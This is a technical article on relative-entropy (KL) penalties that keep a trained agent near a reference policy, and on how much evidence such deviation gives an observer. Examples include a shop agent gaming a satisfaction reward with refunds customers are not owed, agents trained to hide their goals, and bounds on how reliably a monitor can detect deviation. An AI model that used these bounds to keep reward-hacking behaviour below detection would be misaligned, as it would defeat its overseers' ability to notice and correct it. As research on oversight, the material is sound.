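# Relative-entropy penalties on an agent's deviation from a reference policy, and what they do to detectability

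## Reference policies and relative entropy

A relative-entropy penalty is a term in an agent's training objective that lowers the agent's score as its behaviour moves away from a chosen reference policy. Developers of language models routinely train a model to earn reward while penalising it for departing from the model they started with. In statistics, relative entropy, which machine-learning researchers usually call the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how much evidence an observer can expect to gain, by watching the agent, that it is not following the reference policy. The penalty therefore affects both how far an agent can go in pursuit of a faulty reward and how easily an observer can notice that it has done so.

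### Policy, reward and reference

Suppose an online shop uses a program, the agent, to answer customers' emails. For each email, the agent picks an action, such as explaining the delivery terms, offering a refund or passing the message to a person. Its policy gives the probability of each action, given the correspondence so far. The reward is a number that the training process assigns to what the agent does, such as the customer's satisfaction score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected reward. The score is an imperfect measure of what the shop wants, because refunds that customers aren't owed can also raise it.

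How much counts as one action is a choice. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) treats each new element of a sequence as one action and everything generated so far as the situation. Language-model training does the same with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a single email is a long series of actions.

The reference policy is a second rule for choosing among the same actions. It can come from several places, most commonly an earlier stage of a language model's own training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and penalised the new policy for moving away from it. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference today is most often a model that has already learned to follow instructions, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint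 of the same training run. Such a reference is convenient because it gives an exact probability for any text.

A reference policy can also come from trusted people. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) imagine a record of actions by, for example, "randomly sampled humans", whom the designers trust only to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. For the shop, this record would be its archive of emails written by experienced clerks. The archive contains actions but not their probabilities, so a developer has to train a model to imitate the clerks and use that model, which may differ from the clerks, as the reference.

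A population-average policy averages the behaviour of many agents, or of one agent over the goals it might have. If half the clerks never offer refunds and the other half offer them in 2% of emails, the average policy offers them in 1%, though no clerk offers them at that rate.

The last kind of reference is a default, which is what happens if the agent exerts no control. Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions* calls this the passive dynamics of a system and usually models it as a random walk. *Value-complexity tradeoff explains mouse navigational learning* models mice learning where a platform is. Its default is the choices of a mouse that does not know the location, and the penalty rises as the trained mouse's path becomes easier to distinguish from the naive mouse's.

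### Measuring the difference

In any one situation, the relative entropy of the agent to the reference is the expected log ratio of their probabilities, averaged over what the agent does:

KL(agent‖reference) = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / r(a) )

Here p(a) is the agent's probability of action a, r(a) is the reference policy's, and the sum runs over all actions. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The relative entropy is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

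Let the reference offer a refund in 1% of emails and the agent in 2%, and lump everything else together as "no refund". Then

KL(agent‖reference) = 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.01386 − 0.00995 = 0.0039 nats.

Doubling the rate of a rare action adds very little relative entropy. The first term is the evidence from the refunds, each of which doubles the odds that the agent, rather than the reference policy, is acting. The second term is negative because each email without a refund is very slight evidence for the reference policy.

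Swapping the two policies changes the KL divergence, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In the table, the reference is fixed at 1% and the agent's value varies.

| Agent's refund rate | KL(agent‖reference), nats per email | KL(reference‖agent), nats per email |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 | infinite |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 0.0031 |
| 10% | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| 100% | 4.61 | infinite |

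For an agent that stops offering refunds, the divergence is a hundredth of a nat in the middle column and infinite in the right-hand one. The two differ because each is an average over the actions of the first-named policy. As *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, sets out formally, an action to which the first policy gives zero probability adds nothing to the sum, while an action that the first policy takes and the second never takes makes the sum infinite. KL(agent‖reference), the usual direction for a penalty, therefore penalizes an agent much more heavily for adding new actions than for dropping existing ones.

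Researchers often call this direction "mode-seeking", because it lets a policy settle on one favoured kind of behaviour, and call the opposite direction "mass-covering". In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show that these labels are misleading when the objective includes a reward, because with a weak penalty either direction tends to produce a policy concentrated on a single high-reward region.

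Infinite divergence matters for safety because no finite reward can make up for it. If the reference never sends a customer's address to a stranger, an agent that does so once in a million emails has infinite divergence. Todorov requires the agent to give zero probability to whatever the passive dynamics rule out, which usefully excludes physically impossible moves. Cohen and colleagues see the same property as an advantage of KL, since an outcome that is impossible under the reference stays impossible under any policy at finite divergence from it.

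A reference policy that is certain to do nothing would make the penalty for any action infinite, so workable defaults contain some randomness. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some small probability, so using one as the reference seldom rules out an action completely. Raising an action's probability from one in a million under the reference to one in a hundred under the agent adds about 0.08 nats to the penalty per occasion.

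### From one step to an episode

An agent acts many times, and the divergence accumulates. The probability of a whole correspondence is a product: the agent's probability for each of its actions, times the customer's probability for each reply. The customer's factors are the same whichever policy is writing, so they cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. Averaging over the correspondences that the agent itself produces gives the chain rule:

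KL over the episode = expected sum, over all steps, of KL(agent‖reference) at that step.

The expectation is over situations that the agent reaches, so a step where the two policies would differ enormously adds nothing to the penalty if the agent never gets there. When an agent steers into unusual situations, the penalty includes any deviation from the reference policy in them.

At 0.0039 nats an email, the agent with the doubled refund rate accumulates 3.9 nats over 1,000 emails and 39 over 10,000. These totals correspond to likelihood ratios of about 50 to 1 and 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of the agent. Someone reading a single email could learn almost nothing about whether the agent or the reference was acting. Cohen and colleagues describe their measure in the same terms, as the expected evidence that the agent and not the reference chose the actions, but they take the largest value over everything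 the agent might observe instead of the average.

KL figures need to be read with the length of the episode in mind. For one set of runs, Ziegler and colleagues aimed at 8 nats on a task with 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token. Cohen and colleagues allowed 10 nats in one experiment and 20 in another, over 256-token transcripts that included another speaker's text. Spread over the full transcript, 10 nats is 0.04 per token, about an eighth of Ziegler's rate for a slightly larger total. But the agent doesn't have to spread the divergence evenly. In these experiments, the agents used much of it in the first few replies to switch to a different way of behaving, which they could then keep up with little further divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total divergence, since a low per-token average is compatible with a large, early change.

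### Penalty and budget

The penalised objective is

expected reward − β · KL(agent‖reference),

where β (beta) is a positive number that sets the exchange rate between reward and nats. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe it as fixing how much reward it takes to justify a given departure. If β is 10 in the shop's case, doubling the refund rate costs 0.039 points per email, and the agent gains by doing it only if the average satisfaction score goes up by more than that.

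Todorov gives the example of a coin that is fair by default, where heads has a cost of 1 and tails has a cost of 0. The agent may bias the coin, but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the fair coin (so β is 1). Leaving the coin alone gives an average total cost of 0.5. Making it always land tails avoids the cost of heads but incurs a KL penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69, which is worse than doing nothing. The best choice is to make heads come up about 27% of the time, for a total of 0.38. The optimal policy is therefore still random, and its general formula is the starting point of the case for this penalty.

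With a budget instead of a penalty, the agent maximises expected reward while keeping the total divergence below a fixed number of nats. For any budget that binds, some value of the penalty coefficient β leads to the same best policy, so the two methods are equivalent in theory. They behave differently in training because nobody knows that value beforehand. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different divergences, and for some experiments they adjusted β continuously to hit a target. Cohen and colleagues had more trouble with a fixed per-token penalty. Once their agent discovered a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, but a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They eventually built a network that could not exceed its budget.

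A training run can also depart from the written objective. Developers can't sum over every possible text, so they estimate the divergence from samples by computing the log ratio at each token. In the common arrangement that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, they subtract β times that ratio at each token and add the reward for the whole response at the end. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) showed that the penalty's effect depends heavily on where developers place this estimate. When the samples come from the current policy, subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward pushes the policy in the right direction on average. Putting the same quantity directly into the loss function produces a push that averages to zero, so the nominal penalty doesn't systematically pull the policy towards the reference. A popular lower-variance estimate gives a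 biased push when placed in the loss, although training with it stayed stable. The measured divergence is therefore better evidence of how strongly the penalty acted than a statement that developers trained a model "with a KL penalty".

### A short history

The idea comes from control theory. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) proposed penalising a controller for the KL divergence between controlled and uncontrolled behaviour, chiefly because this made hard planning problems easy to solve. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) extended the scheme to the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL. A separate line of work began with worries about agents that optimise a flawed objective too well. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted a first account of quantilizers, agents that sample from the best-scoring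 fraction of a reference policy's actions, on 28 September 2015 (dated from GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the full version that November, for a workshop in 2016. Jaques and colleagues, meanwhile, applied KL control to sequence models. They trained a network on melodies, then rewarded it for obeying rules of music theory and penalised it for straying from what it had learned. Ziegler and colleagues combined the KL penalty with a reward model fitted to human choices between texts, partly to keep the agent within the range where the reward model was valid. This combination became the pattern for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

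Lambert calls the KL term the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026, but it is no longer universal in language-model training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two reasoning projects from 2025 that left it out. Hu and colleagues trained successfully on rule-based rewards without a KL term, and Yu and colleagues removed it because, they argued, good reasoning may require moving far from the initial model.

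### The positions compared

Penalising average deviation, as KL does, is one of several ways to keep an agent near acceptable behaviour. Its weakness is that a low average can hide a large increase in a rare, harmful action. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, as in the earlier example, adds only 0.08 nats, even if the action is deleting the shop's order records. A second way is to cap the largest probability ratio. Under a cap of ten, the deletion could become no more frequent than one in a hundred thousand. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) relays Taylor's proof that quantilizing obtains the highest score under such a cap. A third way is to penalise changes in the world, using impact measures. Such a penalty would apply to the loss of the records however often the clerks had deleted them, but not to unusual wording.

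Each choice also changes what an observer can notice. A KL penalty reduces the average evidence in the agent's record of actions. A ratio cap limits how strongly any one action can point to the agent. An impact penalty reduces the traces the agent leaves in the shop's affairs but still lets it write emails that no clerk would have written.

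## The case for penalising average deviation

The strongest argument for the KL penalty is the policy it produces. For a given reward, reference policy and positive β, exactly one policy maximises the penalised objective, and it has a short formula. The agent multiplies the reference's probability of each action by a factor that depends only on that action's reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. If two actions have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy.

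### Deriving the optimal policy

Take a single decision, with reference probabilities r(a), rewards R(a) and agent's probabilities p(a). The agent maximises

Σ p(a) · R(a) − β · Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / r(a) ),

where the probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard method for maximising under a constraint. Adding a little probability to action a changes the objective at the rate

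R(a) − β · ( ln( p(a) / r(a) ) + 1 ).

At the best policy, this rate is the same for every action that the reference takes. If one action had a higher rate than another, the agent could gain by moving a little probability to it. So R(a) − β · ln( p(a) / r(a) ) is a constant, and rearranging gives

p\*(a) = r(a) · exp( R(a)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ r(a) · exp( R(a)/β ).

Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this kind of reweighting an exponential tilt. In Todorov's coin example, the factor for heads is e⁻¹, so the best probability of heads is 27%.

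A short piece of algebra, which Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, proves that no other policy does as well. The formula implies that R(a) = β · ( ln p\*(a) − ln r(a) + ln Z ). Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference terms, and for any policy p

penalised objective = β · ln Z − β · KL(p‖p\*).

Every other policy scores lower than p\*, by β times its divergence from p\*, since that divergence is zero only when p equals p\*. Training with a KL penalty is therefore the same as moving the policy towards a fixed target. No policy can match the expected reward of p\* with less divergence from the reference, because it would then score higher than p\*. An agent that follows p\* thus gives an observer as little evidence per action, on average, as possible for the reward it earns.

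The same identity suggests why learning can be efficient. KL is nearly flat around its minimum, so an agent that tilts by slightly wrong reward estimates loses only an amount proportional to the square of the error. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved a guarantee of this kind in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, showing that the total shortfall on the penalised objective grows only with the logarithm of the number of learning rounds.

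Over many steps, the formula still gives the optimal policy in each situation, but the action's value replaces its immediate reward. The value is the reward now plus the penalised reward the agent can expect later if it continues optimally. An action that earns no immediate reward can therefore become more likely because of the reward it leads to later. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this policy is the only optimal one, even when situations and actions form a continuum.

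### The effect of β

Suppose the shop's clerks answer complaints with a standard reply 90% of the time, a voucher 9% of the time and a refund 1% of the time. The rewards are 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the factors are 1, e (about 2.72) and e³ (about 20.1). Multiplying the probabilities by these factors gives 0.90, 0.245 and 0.201, which sum to Z = 1.346. Dividing by Z gives the new probabilities, 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

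| β | Standard reply | Voucher | Refund | Average reward | KL(agent‖reference), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 2.28 | 2.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.61 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 squares every factor, so refunds rise from 15% to 72%. Refunds overtake standard replies at a β of about two thirds. As β falls, vouchers become more common at first and then rarer, because their reward is higher than the standard reply's but lower than the refund's.

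As β grows, all the factors approach 1 and the agent approaches the reference. The gain in average reward is then about V/β and the divergence about V/(2β²), where V is the variance of the reward under the reference, so quadrupling the divergence doubles the gain. Korbak and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues found roughly this square-root relationship throughout RLHF training, and list it as something their own theory did not yet explain. The tilt produces this relationship whenever the divergence is small, and at every divergence if rewards under the reference follow a bell curve.

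As β shrinks towards zero, the agent's policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on choosing an action with the highest reward. Only the refund has the highest reward here, so in the limit the agent always gives refunds. The divergence levels off at ln 100, or 4.61 nats, because the clerks gave refunds one time in a hundred. If several actions tie for the highest reward, the agent chooses among them in the same proportions as the reference. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that, in finite many-step problems, the limit is the reward-maximising policy with the least total divergence from the reference, provided that some reward-maximising policy has finite divergence.

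### What the reward leaves alone

Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another removes Z:

p\*(a) / p\*(b) = [ r(a) / r(b) ] · exp( ( R(a) − R(b) ) / β ).

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to analyse image generators. If two actions have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so their odds are the same as under the reference for any β.

This is valuable because rewards usually measure very little of what designers care about. Suppose two replies please customers equally, but one mentions another customer's order, and the clerks choose the discreet reply 99 times out of 100. The satisfaction score doesn't measure privacy, but the agent still keeps the clerks' odds of 99 to 1. An agent that only maximised the score would have no reason to prefer either reply. The protection is limited, because if the indiscreet reply scored higher by β · ln 99, or about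 4.6β, the agent would use the two equally often.

The agent keeps the reference policy's odds between actions with equal reward, so those actions give an observer equal evidence about who acted. The log ratio of the agent's probability to the reference's is R(a)/β − ln Z, which depends on the action only through its reward. At β = 1, a refund gives 2.7 nats of evidence for the agent, a voucher gives 0.7 nats for the agent, and a standard reply gives 0.3 nats for the clerks. The wording of a refund email adds no evidence if the reward ignores wording.

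The formula also limits how far the agent can raise the probability of a rare action. When rewards span a range of D, no action's probability grows by a factor of more than exp(D/β). This maximum factor is about 20 in the example at β = 1 and about 400 at β = 0.5. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds little to the relative entropy, but it can be optimal only if rewards span at least 9.2β. Developers can rely on this limit only if they know the range of rewards, including those an action leads to later.

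The tilt multiplies each action's reference probability by a factor, so an action with zero probability under the reference still has zero probability under the tilt. Jhaveri and colleagues give an example in which the actions are the numbers between 0 and 1, the reference picks among them uniformly, and only one half earns a reward. The reference has zero probability of picking exactly one half, so the penalised agent never earns a reward, however small β is.

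A milder version of the same problem affects actions that are good but rare. *SAGE* (2026), on training language models to reason, objects that correct solutions the reference seldom produces remain much less likely than common ones. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that lowering β doesn't help, because it leaves the odds between equally rewarded answers unchanged, and proposes changing the reward instead. Two good answers become equally likely, by the odds formula, if the rarer one gets a bonus of β times the logarithm of their reference odds.

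Another remedy is to vary the penalty across problems. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gets k attempts at a problem and needs only one to succeed. The optimal policy is still a tilt, but each problem has its own effective β, equal to β / ( k · (1 − s)^(k−1) ), where s is the optimal policy's success rate per attempt. With four attempts, the effective β is 250 times β for a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, and about a third of β for one that it solves 10% of the time. The agent therefore stays close to the reference on easy problems and departs from it on hard ones.

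The penalty preserves the reference's odds whether they reflect knowledge missing from the reward or only a lack of training. Preserving them therefore helps in the first case and hurts in the second. How closely the result resembles the reference also depends on the reward. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), a reward based on the log ratio of a desired distribution to the reference makes the tilt reproduce the desired distribution exactly.

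### Why unpenalised maximisation collapses

Without the penalty, the agent's score is just its average reward. Korbak and colleagues observe that if one text has the highest reward, the optimal policy produces that text every time. They stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. A shop might agree that one email is the best it could send and still not want its agent to send only that email. Korbak and colleagues cite signs of such collapse, including repetitive and less fluent text, in work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

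*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the loss of variety to the objective, and argues that insufficient exploration and weak regularisation do not fully explain it.

When several texts tie for the highest reward, all policies that use only those texts score equally under the unpenalised objective. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs. Three are correct, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. A policy that always gives the first correct answer scores 1, as does a policy that gives the three answers with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, keeping the base model's proportions among them. The first policy has a divergence of 2.30 nats from the base model and the second 0.69, so with any positive β the second, more varied policy scores higher.

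In practice, a small β often doesn't achieve this, because a neural network with limited capacity can't represent the ideal policy exactly. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates in the same toy problem. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps nearly the right proportions. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. Their divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the repetitive candidate scores higher for any β below about 0.064. As β falls further, a small gain in correctness can outweigh a larger loss of variety.

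Differences in reward have a similar effect. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives a β of 0.001 as an example of a low setting. At that β, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A KL term therefore does not ensure variety unless β is large enough relative to the gaps between rewards. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. It argues that the KL penalty then no longer has to prevent collapse and can serve only to keep the agent near the reference.

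### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the likelihood of the evidence under it, then rescales. The tilt has the same form. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference as the prior and exp(R/β) as the likelihood, so the optimal policy is a posterior. It is the reference updated on the assumption that its output is good according to the reward.

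In some cases this reading is literal. If the reward R for an email is the logarithm of the probability that the customer will be satisfied with it, and β is 1, then exp(R) is that probability, and the optimal policy is the distribution of clerks' emails given that the customer was satisfied.

The earlier example fits this reading if we subtract 3 from every reward. This doesn't change the result, because the common factor cancels in Z. The rewards become −3, −2 and 0, which correspond to satisfaction probabilities of 0.05, 0.135 and 1. Updating the clerks' habits on a satisfied customer gives 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15, as before. Setting β to 0.5 squares the likelihoods, as if two independent customers had each been satisfied with the same reply. Lowering β is therefore equivalent to treating the reward as stronger evidence.

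Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that designers should separate the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. A designer can then ask whether a failure came from a badly chosen target or a poor approximation of it. The exponential is only one way to define the target. To ban curse words, a designer can assign a likelihood of 0 to any text with a curse and 1 to all others, which leaves the relative probabilities of acceptable texts unchanged.

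Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) used this separation in *Agentic Monte Carlo*. They wanted the optimal policy for language-model agents that they could not retrain, because they had access only through a commercial interface. Their method runs several copies of the agent in parallel and uses a small trained model to estimate each one's expected future reward. At intervals, it drops unpromising runs and duplicates promising ones. With enough copies and accurate estimates, the surviving runs follow the tilted distribution. The method beat prompting in three test environments (online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game), and with enough computation it also beat a standard reinforcement-learning method that could change a model's parameters.

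Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation without KL minimisation leads to degenerate text, while divergence-minimising methods outside reinforcement learning work well. The mathematics doesn't settle this, since both descriptions have the same optimum. The Bayesian description also doesn't make the reward accurate. If the score overstates how satisfied customers are, the agent updates on false evidence. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

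### Comparison with total variation

Total variation distance is an alternative to KL for measuring how far apart two policies are. It is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one policy into the other. It is symmetric, never exceeds 1 and is easy to interpret. But Cohen and colleagues prove that it makes a poor constraint for this purpose, because when an agent maximises reward within a total-variation budget, only the highest-value actions become more likely.

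To prove this, suppose the agent has raised the probability of some action although a better one exists. The agent could move a little of that extra probability to a best action. Removing it from the first action reduces the distance from the reference by at least as much as adding it to the best action can increase that distance, so the new policy is still within the distance limit and earns more reward. The original policy was therefore not optimal.

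In the shop, a total-variation budget of 0.17 lets the agent earn an average reward of 0.63, the same as the KL-penalised agent at β = 1. The agent uses the whole budget to turn standard replies into refunds, so the probabilities of a standard reply, a voucher and a refund become 0.73, 0.09 and 0.18. The KL-penalised agent also doubles the ordinary rate of vouchers, which the total-variation budget leaves at 9%. If we add a fourth action with a reward of 4 that no clerk has ever taken, such as crediting the customer with a stranger's money, the agent with the total-variation budget takes it 17% of the time, while the KL-penalised agent never does.

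Penalising total variation, instead of capping it, produces abrupt changes in the policy. The penalty is the same for each unit of probability moved, so the agent moves all the probability away from any action whose reward is below the best by more than that penalty, and none from the others. With the original three actions and a penalty of 2.5, the probability of a standard reply falls to zero and that of a refund rises to 91%. With any penalty above 3, the agent keeps the reference policy.

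KL differs because its penalty rises with the ratio between the agent's probability and the reference's. It therefore penalises actions the reference rarely takes more heavily, and spreads the added probability over several good actions. The difference is one of degree, except for actions the reference never takes. The KL-penalised agent also raises the probability of the best-rewarded action by the largest factor, and at β = 0.5 it gives refunds 72% of the time.

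### An average over goals as the reference

So far the reference has been a fixed policy. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, instead use the average of an agent's own behaviour over the goals it might have. An observer sees the agent act and tries to infer its goal. In a given situation, let w(g) be the probability of goal g, p_g(a) the policy for that goal, and m(a) = Σ w(g) · p_g(a) the average policy. The expected divergence from the average is then

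Σ w(g) · KL(p_g‖m) = Σ w(g) · p_g(a) · ln( w(g) · p_g(a) / ( w(g) · m(a) ) ) = I(goal; action).

The middle sum runs over goals and actions. The last equality follows from the definition of mutual information, since w(g) · p_g(a) is the joint probability of goal and action, while w(g) and m(a) are their separate probabilities. Mutual information is how much an observer can expect to learn about the goal from one action. If it is zero, even an observer with unlimited computing power can do no better than guess from the goals' initial probabilities.

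The same identity applies to a population of agents, with each agent's type in place of the goal. In the shop where half the clerks never offer refunds and half offer them in 2% of emails, the groups' divergences from the average are 0.0100 and 0.0039 nats. Their mean, 0.007 nats, is the information one email gives about which kind of clerk wrote it. Identifying the kind of clerk with certainty takes ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so one email gives about 1% of what is needed.

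A population diverges less from its average policy m than from any other reference. For any other reference q, the expected divergence is the mutual information plus KL(m‖q). An agent's situation can reveal its goal, for example when the agent is standing next to the thing it wants. The weights w(g) must therefore be the probabilities of the goals given that situation. Otherwise, the formula overstates how much the action adds to what the situation already reveals.

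A penalty towards the average is meant to hide what sets an agent apart from the others. Strouse and colleagues also reverse its sign to train agents that reveal their goals. The penalty doesn't discourage behaviour that all the agents share. If every clerk gives refunds that customers aren't owed, the average policy does too, so the divergence is zero.

### When the reference moves

Each agent's policy is a tilt of the average policy, and the average depends on all the agents' policies, so it changes as they adapt. The policies and the average must therefore be consistent with each other. One can find the solution by tilting every policy from the current average, recomputing the average, and repeating.

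Penalising deviation from a moving average can give a very different result from penalising deviation from a fixed reference. Suppose three quarters of a population earn 1 for action A and nothing for B, while the remaining quarter earn 1 for B and nothing for A. The reference starts at 50–50, and β is 1. If the reference stays fixed, the minority choose A 27% of the time. If it follows the population's average, the majority pull it towards A, and the minority's use of A rises to 37% in the second round and 46% in the third. Eventually everyone always chooses A. Each agent's divergence from the average is then zero, although the whole population has moved 0.69 nats per action from where it started. The minority continue to choose B some of the time only if β is below about 0.91.

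Developers can create a similar drift on purpose. He et al. argue that a fixed reference slows learning as the agent improves, so they periodically replace it with a recent copy of the agent. In the three-action example, suppose a developer trains at β = 1 until the policy is optimal, makes the result the new reference and trains again. The second tilt multiplies the probabilities by exp(R) again, which gives exactly the policy for β = 0.5, with refunds at 72%. The two stages diverge from their own references by 0.33 and 0.85 nats, but the final policy diverges from the original clerks by 2.84 nats, more than twice the sum.

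## What an observer can detect

Suppose the shop's owner has a record of emails and wants to know whether the reference policy or the agent wrote them. She knows both policies exactly, so she can calculate how probable the record is under each. The KL divergence between the policies limits how reliably she, or anyone else with the same record, can tell which policy wrote the emails. It also determines roughly how many emails she needs.

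### The likelihood-ratio test

For each email, the owner divides its probability under the agent by its probability under the reference and takes the logarithm. She adds up the results to get the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = Σ ln( p(a) / r(a) ), summed over the emails in the record.

If the total exceeds a threshold the observer has chosen, she concludes that the agent is acting. She raises a false alarm if the reference policy is acting instead, and she misses the agent if it is acting but she concludes that the reference policy is. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and misses more common. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same rate of false alarms has a lower rate of misses.

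In the earlier example, the reference offers refunds in 1% of emails and the agent offers them in 2%. Each email that offers a refund adds 0.69 to the total, and each email that doesn't subtracts 0.010. When the agent writes the emails, the total rises by an average of 0.0039 per email, which is KL(agent‖reference). When the reference writes them, it falls by an average of 0.0031 per email, which is KL(reference‖agent). For this reason, *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) uses KL(agent‖reference) to measure deviation for a supervisor who watches an agent's whole path.

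When the agent is acting, a single email's contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.098, which is 25 times its mean. The upward drift grows in proportion to the number of emails, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so the drift doesn't exceed the noise until about 630 emails.

### How much error a given divergence leaves

For a record of fixed length, the lowest achievable sum of the two error probabilities is

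false alarms + misses = 1 − TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over whole records. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, build their analysis of hidden radio signals on this fact. An owner who ignores the record and always answers "reference" has no false alarms and misses every time, for a sum of 1, so a sum near 1 means that the record is almost useless to her.

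Total variation is awkward to calculate for long records, whereas KL simply adds up. Two inequalities convert one into the other. Pinsker's inequality is

TV ≤ √( KL / 2 ).

At a total of 0.1 nats, TV is at most 0.22, so false alarms plus misses come to at least 0.78. Since TV can never exceed 1, the inequality has no content above 2 nats, as Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, points out. He recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which works at any divergence:

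TV ≤ √( 1 − exp(−KL) ).

At a relative entropy of 3 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality allows a total variation distance of up to 0.975, so it guarantees only that an observer's false-positive and false-negative rates sum to at least 0.025. Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter bound up to 1.594 nats, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018).

One of the proofs that Canonne gives for the second inequality is short. For every possible record, take the smaller and the larger of its two probabilities. The smaller ones sum to 1 − TV and the larger ones to 1 + TV, so

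1 − TV² = ( Σ min(p, r) ) · ( Σ max(p, r) ) ≥ ( Σ √(p · r) )² ≥ exp(−KL).

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. For the second, Σ √(p · r) is the average of √(r/p) under the agent's distribution p. The logarithm of this average is at least the average of the logarithm, which is −KL/2.

Both results are lower bounds on the error sum that hold for every pair of policies, and a particular pair can be much harder to tell apart than the bounds imply. The table compares the larger of the two bounds with the lowest error sum the owner could achieve against the 2% agent.

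| Total KL, nats | Emails needed to reach it | Floor on false alarms + misses | Lowest achievable sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 256 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 767 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2,555 | 0.00002 | 0.035 |

At 3 nats, the owner's best rule is to suspect the agent if she counts at least 12 refunds in 767 emails. Her false-alarm rate is then 9% and her miss rate is 16%. These add up to 25%, ten times the floor of 2.5%. Better constants close little of this gap. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) proves a version of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality that raises the floor to 3.4%.

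The inequalities guarantee that detection is difficult when the divergence is small, but not that it is easy when the divergence is large.

### Which direction of KL governs which error

Total variation is symmetric, so the floors hold for either direction of the divergence. The direction matters when the record is long and the owner wants to know how fast her errors vanish. *A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications* (Lami, 2025) states the Chernoff–Stein lemma, which gives these rates, for a null hypothesis and an alternative. With the reference as the null hypothesis, the lowest achievable miss rate after n emails falls roughly as exp( −n · KL(reference‖agent) ) if the owner holds her false-alarm rate at some small value. Exchanging the hypotheses shows that if she holds her miss rate fixed instead, the lowest achievable false-alarm rate falls roughly as exp( −n · KL(agent‖reference)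 ).

KL(reference‖agent), the divergence averaged over the reference's behaviour, controls how often the owner misses the agent. To keep false alarms rare, she has to accept nearly every record that the reference typically produces, which means records with about 1% refunds. She misses the agent when it happens to produce a record like that, and KL(reference‖agent) measures how improbable such records are under the agent.

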